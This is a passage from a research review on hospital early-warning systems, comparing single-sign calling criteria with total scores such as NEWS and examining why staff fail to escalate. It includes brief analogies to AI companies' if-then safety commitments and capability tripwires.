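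Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing wording alone, but the number still contains more information than the advice. Chances of 76% and 99% both become "take the cost", so a student who sees only the advice can't tell a borderline case from a near-certainty or decide according to their own attitude to risk. This missing information could explain part of the 26-point gap.

Both this experiment and the one on roads compared a risk figure with an instruction, not with an observable sign. The instruction gave no reason to act, whereas "Systolic pressure 88" and "88% chance of a loss" both call for action and give a reason, though in different ways. Plausibly, people act more readily on a warning when they can see the evidence behind it, which either a sign or a risk figure can provide. A bare label such as "High" provides very little evidence, so it might do worse than both,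 but neither experiment tested one.

### Finding the sign on the chart

An observable trigger works only if someone spots it among many normal readings. Preece, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *Supporting the detection of patient deterioration*, tested how much this depends on the chart. They showed realistic patient readings on six hospital charts to 45 doctors and nurses and to 46 people who had never used one. Each person saw every chart eight times, four of them with abnormal readings, and had to pick out anything abnormal. Chart design affected how well people recognised abnormal signs. The researchers had earlier reported the experiment to Australia's hospital safety commission in Horswill, Preece and colleagues (2010), *Detecting abnormal vital signs on six observation charts*.

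In *A human factors approach to observation chart design can trump health professionals’ prior chart experience*, Christofidis, Hill and colleagues (2013) compared purpose-built charts with charts that experienced staff had used for years. They found that the benefit of good design could outweigh that of familiarity.

*Observation chart design features affect the detection of patient deterioration* (Christofidis, Hill and colleagues, 2016) reports a later experiment on individual chart features. In it, 205 novices each judged 64 cases of real patient data, shown on eight versions of a chart. They were faster when the chart showed readings as plotted dots instead of written numbers, and when the scoring system was part of the chart instead of a separate table. They also made fewer mistakes with these features when nobody had filled in the scores.

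These experiments hold accuracy constant, since the patient's readings are the same on every chart and only the presentation varies. They weaken the claim that seeing a concrete trigger is nearly the same as recognising it, at least for a nurse who has to scan a page of handwritten figures. They also suggest that a scoring system built into the chart can make the abnormal sign easier to find, so hospitals don't have to choose between single signs and scores for the sake of legibility.

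But participants only had to find the abnormal reading. They didn't have to ring anyone, wait for an answer or explain themselves afterwards, so the results apply only to recognition.

### Planning to act when the moment comes

The most relevant experiments on the step from recognising to acting are about personal plans. An implementation intention is a plan that links a situation to an act, such as "if I have just brushed my teeth, I will take my tablet". It adds when and how to act to an aim such as "I will take my tablets". Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. On average, people who made such plans did 0.65 standard deviations better at reaching their goals. If results follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than about 74% of people without a plan.

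A much larger meta-analysis in 2024 covered 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. At the low end, the average person who made a plan did better than about 61% of those who didn't. Effects were larger when the plan had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed it, and when they were highly motivated to reach the goal.

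This research offers at most indirect support for observable triggers, or for if-then commitments by AI companies, for two reasons. First, it concerns goals that people have chosen for themselves, whereas most triggers are duties that an organisation imposes. A nurse wants the patient to recover but may dread phoning a registrar at 3 a.m., and a company may have promised a safeguard that its managers would now prefer to postpone. Since plans help most when people are highly motivated, they should help less in these cases. Second, a company's plan cannot rely on a cue setting off a habit, as it might in one person. It works only if particular people have the job of noticing the condition and the power to act on it.

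The other difficulty is that the studies mainly compare having a plan with merely having a goal, not one kind of cue with another. "If the total reaches 7, I will phone the registrar" is a valid implementation intention. These plans seem to work by tying the act to a situation that the person will recognise when it arrives, so a blood pressure reading or a completed score should work as a cue. "If the risk becomes unacceptable" probably wouldn't, because there is no particular moment when the person would recognise that it had happened. This favours observable triggers and computed scores over judged levels, but it is an inference from how the plans are supposed to work.

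The finding about rehearsal is easier to apply. A hospital or company can have people practise responding to any kind of trigger, and a drill would also show whether they know whom to call.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the experiments so far, a single person could act alone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied groups in which everyone has to give something up to avoid a shared disaster. They had climate negotiations in mind but didn't tell the players. In Magdeburg, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common project, the first ten at €0.10 apiece and the next ten at €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group fell short of a threshold, each member lost a further sum, normally €15. Before choosing, players proposed a group target and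 pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

Groups cooperated far less when they did not know how many chips they needed to contribute to avoid a loss, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77, and no group avoided the loss. Players facing the uncertain threshold proposed higher targets, about 166 chips on average, but mostly gave less than they had pledged.

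The incentives explain why. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have given 135, a player who holds back one of 15 chips saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player. Every chip also returns €0.05, so the player gets back €0.20 for €1. In general, the last chip is worth giving if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, is at least €1, which is true up to a width of about 15.8.

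Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Possible threshold | Return to the buyer on a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
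| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 (the other 6 had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

As predicted, cooperation broke down as the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20. Other experimenters have found that groups do especially badly when they don't know the odds for where the threshold lies. An uncertain threshold still seems to draw larger contributions than no threshold.

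Having a precise rule is different from knowing where the danger lies. Players facing the widest range could have agreed on an exact target of 200 chips, which would have kept them completely safe, but only 29% proposed it. In the questionnaire afterwards, players said they thought a lower target would be more credible to the others. A precise number didn't help, because each player knew that stopping a little short of it would probably make no difference.

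The games have little bearing on hospitals, where one nurse's call can be enough to get help to the patient. They look more like the position of several AI companies, each of which loses business if it stops while the others carry on. The companies could agree on an exact tripwire without anyone knowing which capability makes a catastrophe likely, and each would then have a reason to go slightly past it. Barrett and Dannenberg propose attaching a penalty to breaking the agreement itself, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

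## Hospital studies of single-sign criteria and total scores

Hospitals have used both kinds of trigger for decades, so their records come closer to a direct comparison than any laboratory experiment. But papers often conflate two questions. The first is whether single signs or total scores better predict which patients will deteriorate, and the second is which kind gets staff to call for help. Researchers can answer the first from old records by working out which patients each trigger would have identified. To answer the second, they have to find the patients who met a trigger and check whether anyone called, which is much more work. The studies below mostly did this for one kind of trigger at a time.

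### Predicting who will deteriorate

*Risk stratification of hospitalized patients on the wards* (2013) compared several systems in a database of more than 59,000 ward admissions. Weighted total scores were generally the most accurate at predicting deterioration, and single-sign systems the least. The best score for predicting cardiac arrest had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83, which means it had an 83% chance of ranking a random patient who went on to have an arrest above a random patient who didn't. Ranking patients by chance would give an AUC of 0.5.

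This measure slightly disadvantages single signs. A yes-or-no trigger sorts patients into only two groups, and a pair of patients in the same group counts as a tie worth half a point. The AUC of such a trigger is the average of its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and its specificity (the share of other cases in which it raises no alarm). NEWS loses accuracy in the same way if a hospital acts at only one cut-off. In a very large British dataset, the full range of NEWS totals had an AUC of 0.88. A total of 7 or more, used as a yes-or-no trigger, had a sensitivity of 44.5% and a specificity of 97.4%, which gives an AUC of 0.71.

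That dataset comes from Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016). In *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components*, they avoided the problem by comparing single signs with NEWS at matching rates of false alarms. They applied NEWS and 44 different lists of single signs to 2.2 million sets of readings from a hospital in Portsmouth. For each set, they checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours. The lists' sensitivity ranged from 19.6% to 71.2%, and they raised false alarms on 1.5% to 28.5% of the sets not followed by such an event. Some lists caught more cases than a NEWS total of 7, but all of those also raised more false alarms. At the same rate of false alarms, NEWS would have caught more cases than any of the 44 lists.

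Smith and colleagues left out the "worried" criterion because staff can call out of concern under either system. Two of them had helped the Royal College of Physicians with NEWS, and their hospital had a royalty agreement for the software that recorded the readings. But researchers elsewhere have found similar results. Tirkkonen, Olkkola and colleagues (2014), in *Medical emergency team activation*, compared NEWS with conventional yes-or-no criteria on general wards. According to Smith and colleagues, high NEWS totals were associated with serious adverse events and higher mortality in that study, but the yes-or-no criteria were not.

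*Vital Sign Charts & Early Warning Systems* (2024), a literature review for New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission (HQSC), describes two American comparisons that included Between the Flags, the colour-coded chart behind the two-step system in New South Wales. The table gives each system's AUC for predicting serious deterioration.

| System | How it works | Chicago hospital | Five US hospitals |
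|---|---|---|---|
| Between the Flags | Single signs, two levels | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| MEWS | Total of points | Not tested | 0.70 |
| Q-ADDS | Total of points, plus limits for single signs | 0.71 | Not tested |
| NEWS | Total of points | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| eCART | Computer model that also uses laboratory results | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Some of the gap separating Between the Flags from NEWS will come from the chart's small number of levels, for the reason given above. The computer model's lead over NEWS is about as large, and the researchers in Chicago thought adding information to a system probably improves it more than adjusting the limits.

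The main evidence on the other side comes from two large hospitals in Minnesota. In *Evaluating Automated Rules for Rapid Response System Alarm Triggers*, Romero-Brufau, Morlan and colleagues (2017) applied NEWS, several other scores and the hospitals' own single-sign criteria to a year of records from 34,898 patients. Among medical patients, NEWS detected 64% of events and the single-sign criteria detected 59%, and 7% of each method's alarms were true. Among surgical patients, each method detected 53% of events, and 6% of its alarms were true.

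This tie probably overstates how well single signs predict events compared with total scores. About half of the events (1,709 of 3,332) were calls to the emergency team, and staff at these hospitals called the team on single signs. If a nurse called about a low blood pressure, the call itself counted as an event, so the low blood pressure counted as a correct prediction.

The hospital used only the single signs. Since both triggers had the same share of false alarms, a hospital like this could have used both and compared how often staff responded to each.

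### What a few extra cases cost

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, used 942,887 sets of readings to study what single signs add for a hospital that already uses a score. They come from the same Portsmouth group, and their figures match those behind the Royal College's decision to demote the single sign scoring 3. The last column below is calculated from their daily averages.

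| Staff escalate when | Escalations a day | Serious outcomes detected a day | Escalations per outcome detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 | 74 |
| The total is 5 or more, or any one sign scores 3 | 307 | 3.08 | 100 |
| Difference | 87 | 0.09 | about 970 |

The single signs would have detected one more serious outcome about every 11 days, but would have required nearly 1,000 extra escalations to do so. Few of these would have found a serious outcome because patients with a total of 5 had about four times the risk of patients whose total of 3 came from one abnormal sign. Patient B, whose only abnormal sign was a systolic pressure of 88, belongs to the lower-risk group.

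These figures may make single signs look less useful than they are. Jarvis and colleagues point out that a doctor can more easily spot and treat one badly abnormal sign than several slightly abnormal ones. If staff were already worried about patients like B and treated them promptly, fewer of those patients would have died or needed intensive care, and their low blood pressures would look fairly harmless in the records.

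Some NEWS limits are also mild. A breathing rate of 25 scores 3, whereas the usual emergency-team list requires a rate above 30. So the finding is evidence against calling a doctor for moderately abnormal single signs, but much weaker evidence against calling for extreme ones. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep a single-sign rule with stricter limits.

Smith and colleagues see an advantage in NEWS because a hospital can move the cut-off to suit its staffing. HQSC reports that a cut-off of 5 requires a response to 9% of checks and detects 73% of deaths within 24 hours, while a cut-off of 7 requires a response to 4% of checks and detects 56% of those deaths. But hospitals can adjust single signs too. When the researchers in Chicago lowered the blood pressure limit in Q-ADDS from 90 to 80, the system produced 45% fewer emergency-team alerts, and the share of cases it caught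 at that alert level fell only from 17% to 14%. So when a study compares one published list with one published score, a difference in strictness can easily look like a difference between single signs and total scores.

Patients with a single abnormal sign also do better after the team has come. *Evaluation of calling criteria for the rapid response system* (Shoaib, Chalmers and colleagues, 2021) examined 262 emergency-team calls at a hospital that accepts both kinds of trigger. Of the patients with a single abnormal sign, 4.2% died or moved to palliative care, compared with 16% of those with several. If staff respond more readily to single signs, they may be favouring patients who need the team less.

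Romero-Brufau and colleagues go further and argue that staff may be right not to call every time. Their single-sign rule would have gone off about 81 times a day across the two hospitals, but staff called the team only about five times a day. The written criteria asked for an "acute and persistent change", so many of those readings probably didn't qualify, and someone had to judge which ones did. Even so, calling the team for every reading would have overwhelmed it, and about 93% of the visits would have been to patients who had no event in the following day. Audits that count every unanswered trigger as a failure don't account for this.

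### How often staff act

Audits of how staff responded when a patient met a trigger found failure rates from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths. The researchers counted such different things that these rates can't be compared, although they seem at first to favour single signs.

The worst figure comes from Bispebjerg hospital in Copenhagen, which uses a score based on NEWS. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* (Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen, 2017) reports that an audit there found staff had fully followed the protocol in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events, such as cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths. Most of the failures were due to late checks rather than failure to call for help. Staff were late with the required checks in 81% of the cases, and they did everything else correctly in 12 of the remaining 27 or so. They did better on escalation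 alone, with nurses escalating correctly for 60% of the patients who scored 3 or more and doctors for 41% of those who scored 6 or more. The protocol requires a senior doctor or the emergency team at a total of 9, and half of the patients at that score got one.

Pedro Hispano, near Porto, is the single-sign hospital with a low failure rate. In *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016) studied 285 calls to the hospital's emergency team and found a failure in 63 (22.1%). They defined a failure as a delay of more than 15 minutes after a patient met the criteria, but their results table describes the same 63 as patients who met the criteria six hours before the call. The study included only patients who eventually got a call, so the 22.1% leaves out anyone for whom staff never called the team.

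MERIT, the trial across 23 hospitals, also used single-sign criteria. Staff called the team for only 30% of patients who met the criteria before going to intensive care, according to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019).

| Hospital | Trigger | Whom the researchers counted | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bispebjerg, Copenhagen | Total score | 144 serious adverse events | Any departure from the protocol, including late checks | 92% |
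| Pedro Hispano, near Porto | Single signs | 285 calls to the team | A call that came late | 22% |
| MERIT hospitals | Single signs | Patients who met the criteria before going to intensive care | No call to the team | 70% |
| A Dutch teaching hospital | Total score | 73 patients who reached a total of 3 | No record that anyone consulted a doctor or the team | 32% |

The two single-sign rows differ by 48 percentage points, and much of that difference must come from which patients the researchers counted. A later analysis of MERIT found delayed calls in 30.2% of patients, close to the Portuguese figure. The failure rate in MERIT is therefore about 30% if we count late calls, or 70% if we count patients who never got a call.

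Most of these samples are also biased towards failure. If a nurse calls early and the team prevents a cardiac arrest, the patient never enters an audit of cardiac arrests. The Dutch study, Leenen and Mondria's *Variation in nurses' compliance with an Early Warning Score protocol* (2024), avoids this by including everyone who stayed at least 48 hours on three wards, apart from groups the score protocol didn't cover, such as dying patients. Leenen and Mondria took the first total of 3 or more for each patient and looked for any note that staff had consulted a doctor or the emergency team. They found one for 50 of 73 patients. But the notes didn't show how quickly staff had acted, so a consultation that came hours late would still have counted as correct.

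### Missing readings

In the Dutch hospital, 29% of the sets of readings were too incomplete to produce a total. The missing reading was usually the breathing rate, which nurses have to count by watching the patient's chest. Nurses can't calculate a total when a sign is missing, but they can still check the signs they have measured against a single-sign list. Half of the incomplete sets included a blood pressure, so a very low one could have triggered a call.

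Staff also make arithmetic mistakes. Difonzo describes a study in which staff miscalculated NEWS for 18.9% of patients, more often when the score was high. In a simulation, only 11% of trained nurses calculated an older score correctly. Software can prevent these mistakes, as it did in the Dutch hospital, but it can't fill in a missing breathing rate.

Missing readings distort the audits too, because researchers can count a response as late only if staff recorded the abnormal reading that should have prompted it. In Barbosa and colleagues' data, a third of the calls for an abnormal pulse or blood pressure came late (25 of 75), compared with 9% of those for an abnormal breathing rate (4 of 45). Staff may have taken abnormal breathing more seriously, or some late calls may have gone undetected because earlier abnormal readings were missing. In most of the studies that Difonzo reviewed, staff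 recorded the breathing rate only 14–17% of the time, so many patients may have been breathing too fast for hours without a record that would show the call was late.

*Factors associated with delayed activation of medical emergency team and excess mortality* (Tirkkonen, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues, 2013) covers 569 visits by the emergency team at a Finnish hospital where 45 of the 769 ward beds had automatic monitors. Difonzo gives the failure rate as 81% for patients on the monitors and 53% for the rest. The monitors probably recorded abnormal readings that nobody would have noticed in an ordinary bed, which seems likelier than their making nurses so much less willing to call. Patients in monitored beds may also have been sicker. A hospital that switches to a score, and so starts to insist on complete readings, could therefore appear to get worse at calling for help only because it keeps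 better records.

### Variation under the same trigger

Response rates often differ between hospitals and wards that use the same kind of trigger, which suggests that the form of the trigger isn't the main influence. Nine of the 31 studies in Difonzo's review measured late or missing calls to emergency teams, and the rates ranged from 21.4% to 57%. The review doesn't separate these rates by type of trigger. At one hospital, the rate of late calls fell from 40.3% to 22% in the five years after it introduced its team, a larger drop than most people would expect from rewording the criteria.

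The three Dutch wards used the same score and the same protocol. Staff responded correctly to 77% of patients on the surgical ward, 74% on the internal medicine ward and 57% on the lung ward. With only 22 to 28 patients in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. The wards did clearly differ in how often they recorded a full set of signs, which was 64% of the time on the lung ward and about 73% on the others.

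The difference was larger between patients who had a complication during their stay and those who didn't. Among patients whose total reached at least 3, staff responded correctly to 85% of those with a complication and 55% of those without. The patients with complications may have had higher totals, but it is also quite likely that they looked ill and that staff acted on what they saw as much as on the total. If so, the missed responses did less harm than the overall rate suggests.

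Responses don't always improve as the score rises. HQSC cites a review of seven European studies in which higher scores were associated with worse compliance with the escalation rules. Graded alarms in the laboratory showed the opposite pattern, but the red alarms there were nearly always true, and people could answer them without disturbing a colleague. On a ward, even a high total usually isn't followed within 24 hours by the event it warns of, and the nurse has to call somebody more senior.

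### Hospitals that changed their system

When a hospital switches between single-sign criteria and a total score, the two can be compared with mostly the same staff and the same kinds of patient. Bispebjerg replaced its list of single signs with a score in May 2012, according to *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system* (Sørensen and Petersen, 2015). But that study covers 308 emergency-team calls from December 2013 to August 2014, all after the change, and reports what happened to the patients once the team had come. The audit of 144 serious events also concerns the score. Neither gives the rate at which staff had called under the old list.

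Even a good count from before 2012 wouldn't show the effect of the wording alone, because the hospital changed the required response at the same time. Its new protocol set different steps for different totals, beginning with a call to the doctor on duty, and trained staff led its introduction on the wards. The training or the new steps could have caused any change in the number of calls.

HQSC describes a study of Between the Flags, a change on a much larger scale. The study covered 35 hospitals in New South Wales and about 7 million admissions between 2010 and 2016. Cardiac arrests fell 23%, from 0.91 per 1,000 admissions during the introduction of the charts to 0.70 afterwards. Over the same period, emergency-team calls rose from fewer than 10 per 1,000 admissions to more than 25.

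This is the best evidence that staff will call for help on single signs in large numbers. But the study didn't count the patients who met the criteria, so it can't give a response rate. Calls could have risen because staff acted on a larger share of the triggers or because the charts made more patients qualify. The state also trained staff and set up new oversight when it introduced the charts, and no comparison group used a score. Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson still thought in *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* (2016) that researchers needed to find out how the charts affected failures to call.

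Most British hospitals have moved to NEWS. HQSC reports that, across 106 of them, NEWS was associated with 9.4% fewer cardiac arrests on wards than other warning systems. Replacing paper with an electronic system was associated with 9.8% fewer, whichever warning system the hospital used. The other systems were a mixture, so the first figure doesn't compare total scores with single signs. The second suggests that recording readings electronically matters about as much as the choice of warning system, although hospitals that could afford the software may have been better run in other ways.

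Results were much worse at two American hospitals, one academic and one community, that added NEWS to their electronic records with an automatic alert at a total of 7. Staff ignored the alert in 86% of cases, and the rate of death or transfer to intensive care didn't change. This shows that staff can ignore a computed score on a large scale. The study can't show whether they would have ignored "systolic pressure 88" less often if the same software had shown it equally often.

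None of these studies isolates the effect of wording. Studies in hospitals that use both kinds of trigger at once could come closer. New Zealand's national chart, in use since 2018, requires escalation for a high total score or a single extreme sign. Researchers there could count how often patients met each trigger and how often staff called for help, with the same nurses, the same charts and, at the most urgent level, the same team. Shoaib and colleagues had most of what this comparison needs at their hospital, but they counted only the calls staff made, not the ones they missed. Researchers would still have to match the patients on how ill they looked.

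### What the trials compared

Randomised trials address the problem that hospitals which adopt a new system may differ from those that don't. But the main trials compared a whole system with ordinary care, rather than one kind of trigger with another.

MERIT, published in 2005, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team with single-sign criteria or continue without one. Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care were about as common in hospitals with the team as in those without it. The low rate of calls is one plausible reason. In the later analysis that Difonzo describes, patients with delayed calls had 1.79 times the odds of dying. The delay may have harmed them, but staff may also have hesitated over patients who were already close to death.

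A Belgian trial did much the same for NEWS, together with a standard way of passing on information about a patient. According to HQSC, unexpected deaths were 1.5 per 1,000 admissions with ordinary care and 0.7 with NEWS. After adjustment for time and for differences between hospitals, the difference in deaths could have been due to chance. Half of the 14 hospitals dropped out, so the trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit. In a later analysis of the same data, better compliance with the protocol was associated with lower mortality, even after adjustment for age and other illnesses. Following the score may have helped patients, or wards with more or better nurses may have both followed the protocol more closely and kept more patients alive.

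Comparing the two trials doesn't help much, because they took place in different countries about a decade apart and both results are compatible with no effect. Reviews of trials don't settle the question either. HQSC reports that a 2021 Cochrane review found little or no difference in deaths or unplanned admissions to intensive care. But *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* lists both scores and single-sign criteria among the systems in that review, so the review's overall conclusion is about the effect of having any such system.

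The CONCERN trial (2025) had a much better result with a different kind of score. Its software estimated risk from how nurses kept their records, such as recording extra readings or adding comments, on the theory that nurses watch a patient more closely when something worries them. The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units in the United States to use the score or carry on as usual. Patients in the units with the score had about a 36% lower risk of death and about a 25% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which may mean that staff moved patients sooner.

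This counts against any general claim that staff disregard risk levels, though it is less clear why the score helped. It drew on the nurses' own concern, which on most wards reaches a doctor only if a nurse decides to call, so it may have given doctors information they would otherwise have lacked. The other units gave ordinary care, so the trial can't show whether staff would have done as well with a message that named the sign, such as "nurse has checked this patient four times since midnight".

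## Why staff do not call, and what changes when the call is automatic

An audit can show that nobody called for a patient who met the criteria, but not why, so researchers have mostly relied on interviews to find the reasons. Petersen and colleagues followed up the poor results at Bispebjerg with five focus groups in 2014, involving 18 nurses from two acute wards. Head nurses nominated the participants and an intensive-care doctor led the discussions, so some nurses may have held back, although many criticised the emergency team.

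*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combines that study with 17 others from 2011 onwards. Researchers interviewed or watched 599 staff at work, mainly nurses and doctors, in seven countries. The table shows how many of the 18 studies mention each reason. The last column is an inference from the rest of the evidence, and O'Neill and colleagues did not assess it.

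| Reason for not calling | Studies, of 18 | Could clearer wording help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff, especially to do the checks | 8 | No |
| Some patients' usual readings lie outside the limits | 8 | No, but different limits could |
| The hospital had no clear policy | 4 | Yes |
| Staff didn't know the policy | 6 | Partly, if it is easier to remember |
| Staff were too confident in their own judgement | 5 | Partly |
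| Staff feared a reprimand or looking stupid | 7 | Partly |
| Staff had to get past senior colleagues | 8 | Partly |
| The team responded badly or didn't come | 8 | No |

These counts don't show how often each reason stopped a call. Interviewees may also recall an insult more readily than a check that somebody forgot.

### Readings that never reach the chart

The Bispebjerg nurses said they often skipped checks when the ward was busy, and accepted this as long as they felt the patient was safe. They also let patients sleep and watched them from a distance. Only a few doubted that they could tell sleep from unconsciousness that way. During emergencies they took readings often but wrote them on paper, and usually did not enter them in the electronic record later. Some of the checks recorded as late in the hospital's audit may therefore have been done on time.

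Often one person takes a patient's readings and another decides what to do about them. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues interviewed 16 nurses at a British hospital for *Critical Points of Risk* (2024) and found that delegating the readings to unregistered staff led to uncertainty and delay. In three of O'Neill and colleagues' studies, junior staff described telling a senior colleague about a deteriorating patient, seeing nothing happen, and being blamed afterwards. Rewording the trigger would not address any of these problems.

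### When a raised score seems normal

The Bispebjerg protocol requires nurses to inform the doctor on call when a patient's total reaches 3. Nurses in the focus groups said they hardly ever did, because so many patients had totals between 3 and 6. On the medical ward they typically waited until the total was at least 7. One nurse expected a doctor to respond to a total of 3 by asking for new readings in an hour, and thought the doctor would come only for "something specific I could put my finger on".

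That remark is the interviews' most direct support for observable triggers, since it suggests that a sign can persuade a doctor when a total can't. But a total of 3 is a weak warning. Petersen and colleagues cite research in which only 0.41% of patients with totals in this range died within 48 hours of admission, though there were so many of these patients that they still made up almost 40% of the deaths. A doctor might be just as unmoved by a breathing rate of 25, which scores 3 on its own. A hospital could also keep its score and tell nurses to name the signs behind it when they phone, which would be an easy way to get much of the benefit.

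Nurses had other reasons to distrust scores. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* (Ede, Jeffs and colleagues, 2019) draws on 55 hours of observation at two British hospital sites, where nurses questioned how many sick patients the score caught and how many of its alarms were false. The Danish nurses pointed out that a patient's breathing rate can climb from 25 to 44 without adding a point, because 25 already scores the maximum. A limit of 30 on breathing rate alone would catch that change.

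Some nurses don't call because they think they can manage. Nadaf and colleagues found that junior nurses relied too heavily on the score, while senior nurses tended to treat deteriorating patients themselves. Petersen and colleagues cite an Australian study in which staff didn't follow the calling criteria in 42% of cases, mainly because they were confident they could cope without help. A stricter or plainer trigger might make such nurses hesitate, but it wouldn't make them doubt that they can cope.

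### Fear of the people who come

Most of the Bispebjerg nurses had been upset by an encounter with the emergency team. Some felt that the team talked down to them, and some had to persuade the team's nurse to come. The hospital allowed any staff member to call the team, but many nurses no longer did so on their own initiative. One had suggested calling the team, but the ward's doctors refused.

Observable triggers don't remove this fear. In one study, O'Neill and colleagues interviewed 15 nurses at an Australian hospital with single-sign criteria, who also said they hesitated because they might look like idiots.

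A written trigger helps a nurse defend a call. In nine of the 18 studies, staff treated the criteria as permission to go over a colleague's head. A British nurse found the score useful when phoning a stranger at night who didn't know how good the nurse's judgement was. An Irish nurse said that "once you call you're protected". Both nurses were talking about total scores, so an agreed number seems to protect the caller even if it doesn't describe something visible.

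Nurses can also find the criteria clear and still be unsure whether to call. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System* (Blotsky, Mardini and Jayaraman, 2016) describes a Montreal ward that introduced seven criteria and told nurses to phone the senior resident directly. Six months later, 14 of the 20 nurses surveyed had used the system. Eleven of them thought the criteria were clear, yet six had sometimes found it hard to know when to call, mainly because a junior doctor was nearby or they couldn't reach the senior resident.

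A nurse's call does not always bring a clinician to the bedside. In *The fifth vital sign?*, nurses rated how worried they were about each patient. When the rating rose to 2 during a shift, they phoned the responsible clinician in 93% of cases, and the clinician came to the bedside in 29%. When it rose to 4, the figures were 98% and 43%. Some clinicians may have dealt with the problem by phone, but most of the drop-off came after the nurse had reported it. Rewording the trigger can't fix that, so a hospital has to specify who must come and how soon.

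### Calling on worry alone

The "worried" criterion is the least observable trigger on a ward, because nobody else can check whether a nurse was worried. Hospitals vary widely in how often staff give it as a reason.

| Hospital | Calls studied | Share due to staff concern |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | 4,634 | 27% worry alone; 39% worry with abnormal signs |
| Montreal | 95 | 24% |
| A US hospital | 474, all within 12 hours of admission from the emergency department | 2.7% |

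The São Paulo figures come from Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, the Montreal figure from Blotsky and colleagues, and the American one from *Vital Signs Predict Rapid-Response Team Activation*. Record-keeping probably explains part of the difference. A worried nurse who also sees a low blood pressure may write down only the blood pressure, whereas the São Paulo hospital recorded the worry as well.

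Worry often has visible causes that the chart doesn't include. When questioned, the Danish nurses who took extra readings on a "gut feeling" said they had noticed signs such as skin colour, sweating or the way the patient was breathing. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found 37 such signs and symptoms. It also found that nurses frequently describe worry before the vital signs change. However, almost all the evidence was retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may wrongly remember being worried.

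Many of the São Paulo patients whose nurses called on worry alone were seriously ill. Of these patients, 40% went to intensive care, compared with 50% of those with abnormal signs alone. Gentil and colleagues suggest that early calls may have prevented some transfers, but the patients in the worry-only group may also have been less ill. In *The fifth vital sign?*, the chance of an emergency-team call within 24 hours was 16% after a worry rating of 2 or more, 37% after 3 or more and 63% after 4. These figures are somewhat circular, because a worried nurse is more likely to call the team.

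None of this shows how reliably nurses act on worry, because nurses who keep a worry to themselves usually leave no record of it. Researchers in Adelaide who reviewed the charts of 206 patients found only four entries for "worried", all of which had led to a call. Staff apparently recorded their worry only when they called, so this 100% response rate doesn't show how often they acted on it. The interviews suggest that many nurses stay silent. One Australian nurse told researchers that colleagues still expected a telling-off for calling on concern, although the criterion was printed on the cards they carried. In *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, nurses on a general ward were sometimes unsure whether others would consider their reason for calling appropriate. A feeling is harder to defend than a blood pressure of 88 because the nurse has no number to point to.

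### Letting families call

Since 2024, hospitals in England have been introducing Martha's Rule, which gives patients and families a way to call for help too. It is named after Martha Mills, who died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital, where staff didn't respond to her family's concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under the rule, staff must ask patients and families at least daily how the patient is. Families can request an urgent review if they think nobody is responding to a decline, and staff can ask for a review by a different team.

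NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) gives figures for September 2024 to February 2026. The row for patients and families is the total minus the staff calls.

| Caller | Calls | Helped to identify acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,781 | 1,080 (61%) |
| Patients and families | 10,520 | 2,967 (28%) |
| Total | 12,301 | 4,047 (33%) |

The calls led to changes in treatment for 2,310 patients, including 524 potentially life-saving transfers to a higher level of care, or about one transfer for every 23 calls. Many of the other calls dealt with real problems, such as late medication or poor communication. The figures have no comparison group, so it is unknown how many of the 524 would have been transferred anyway.

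The trigger here is very vague, so precise wording can't explain the results. The change was in who could start a review and whether the patient's own doctors could block it. Staff made calls even though they already had the ordinary ways of getting help. Martha's parents see these calls as evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge affect care every day.

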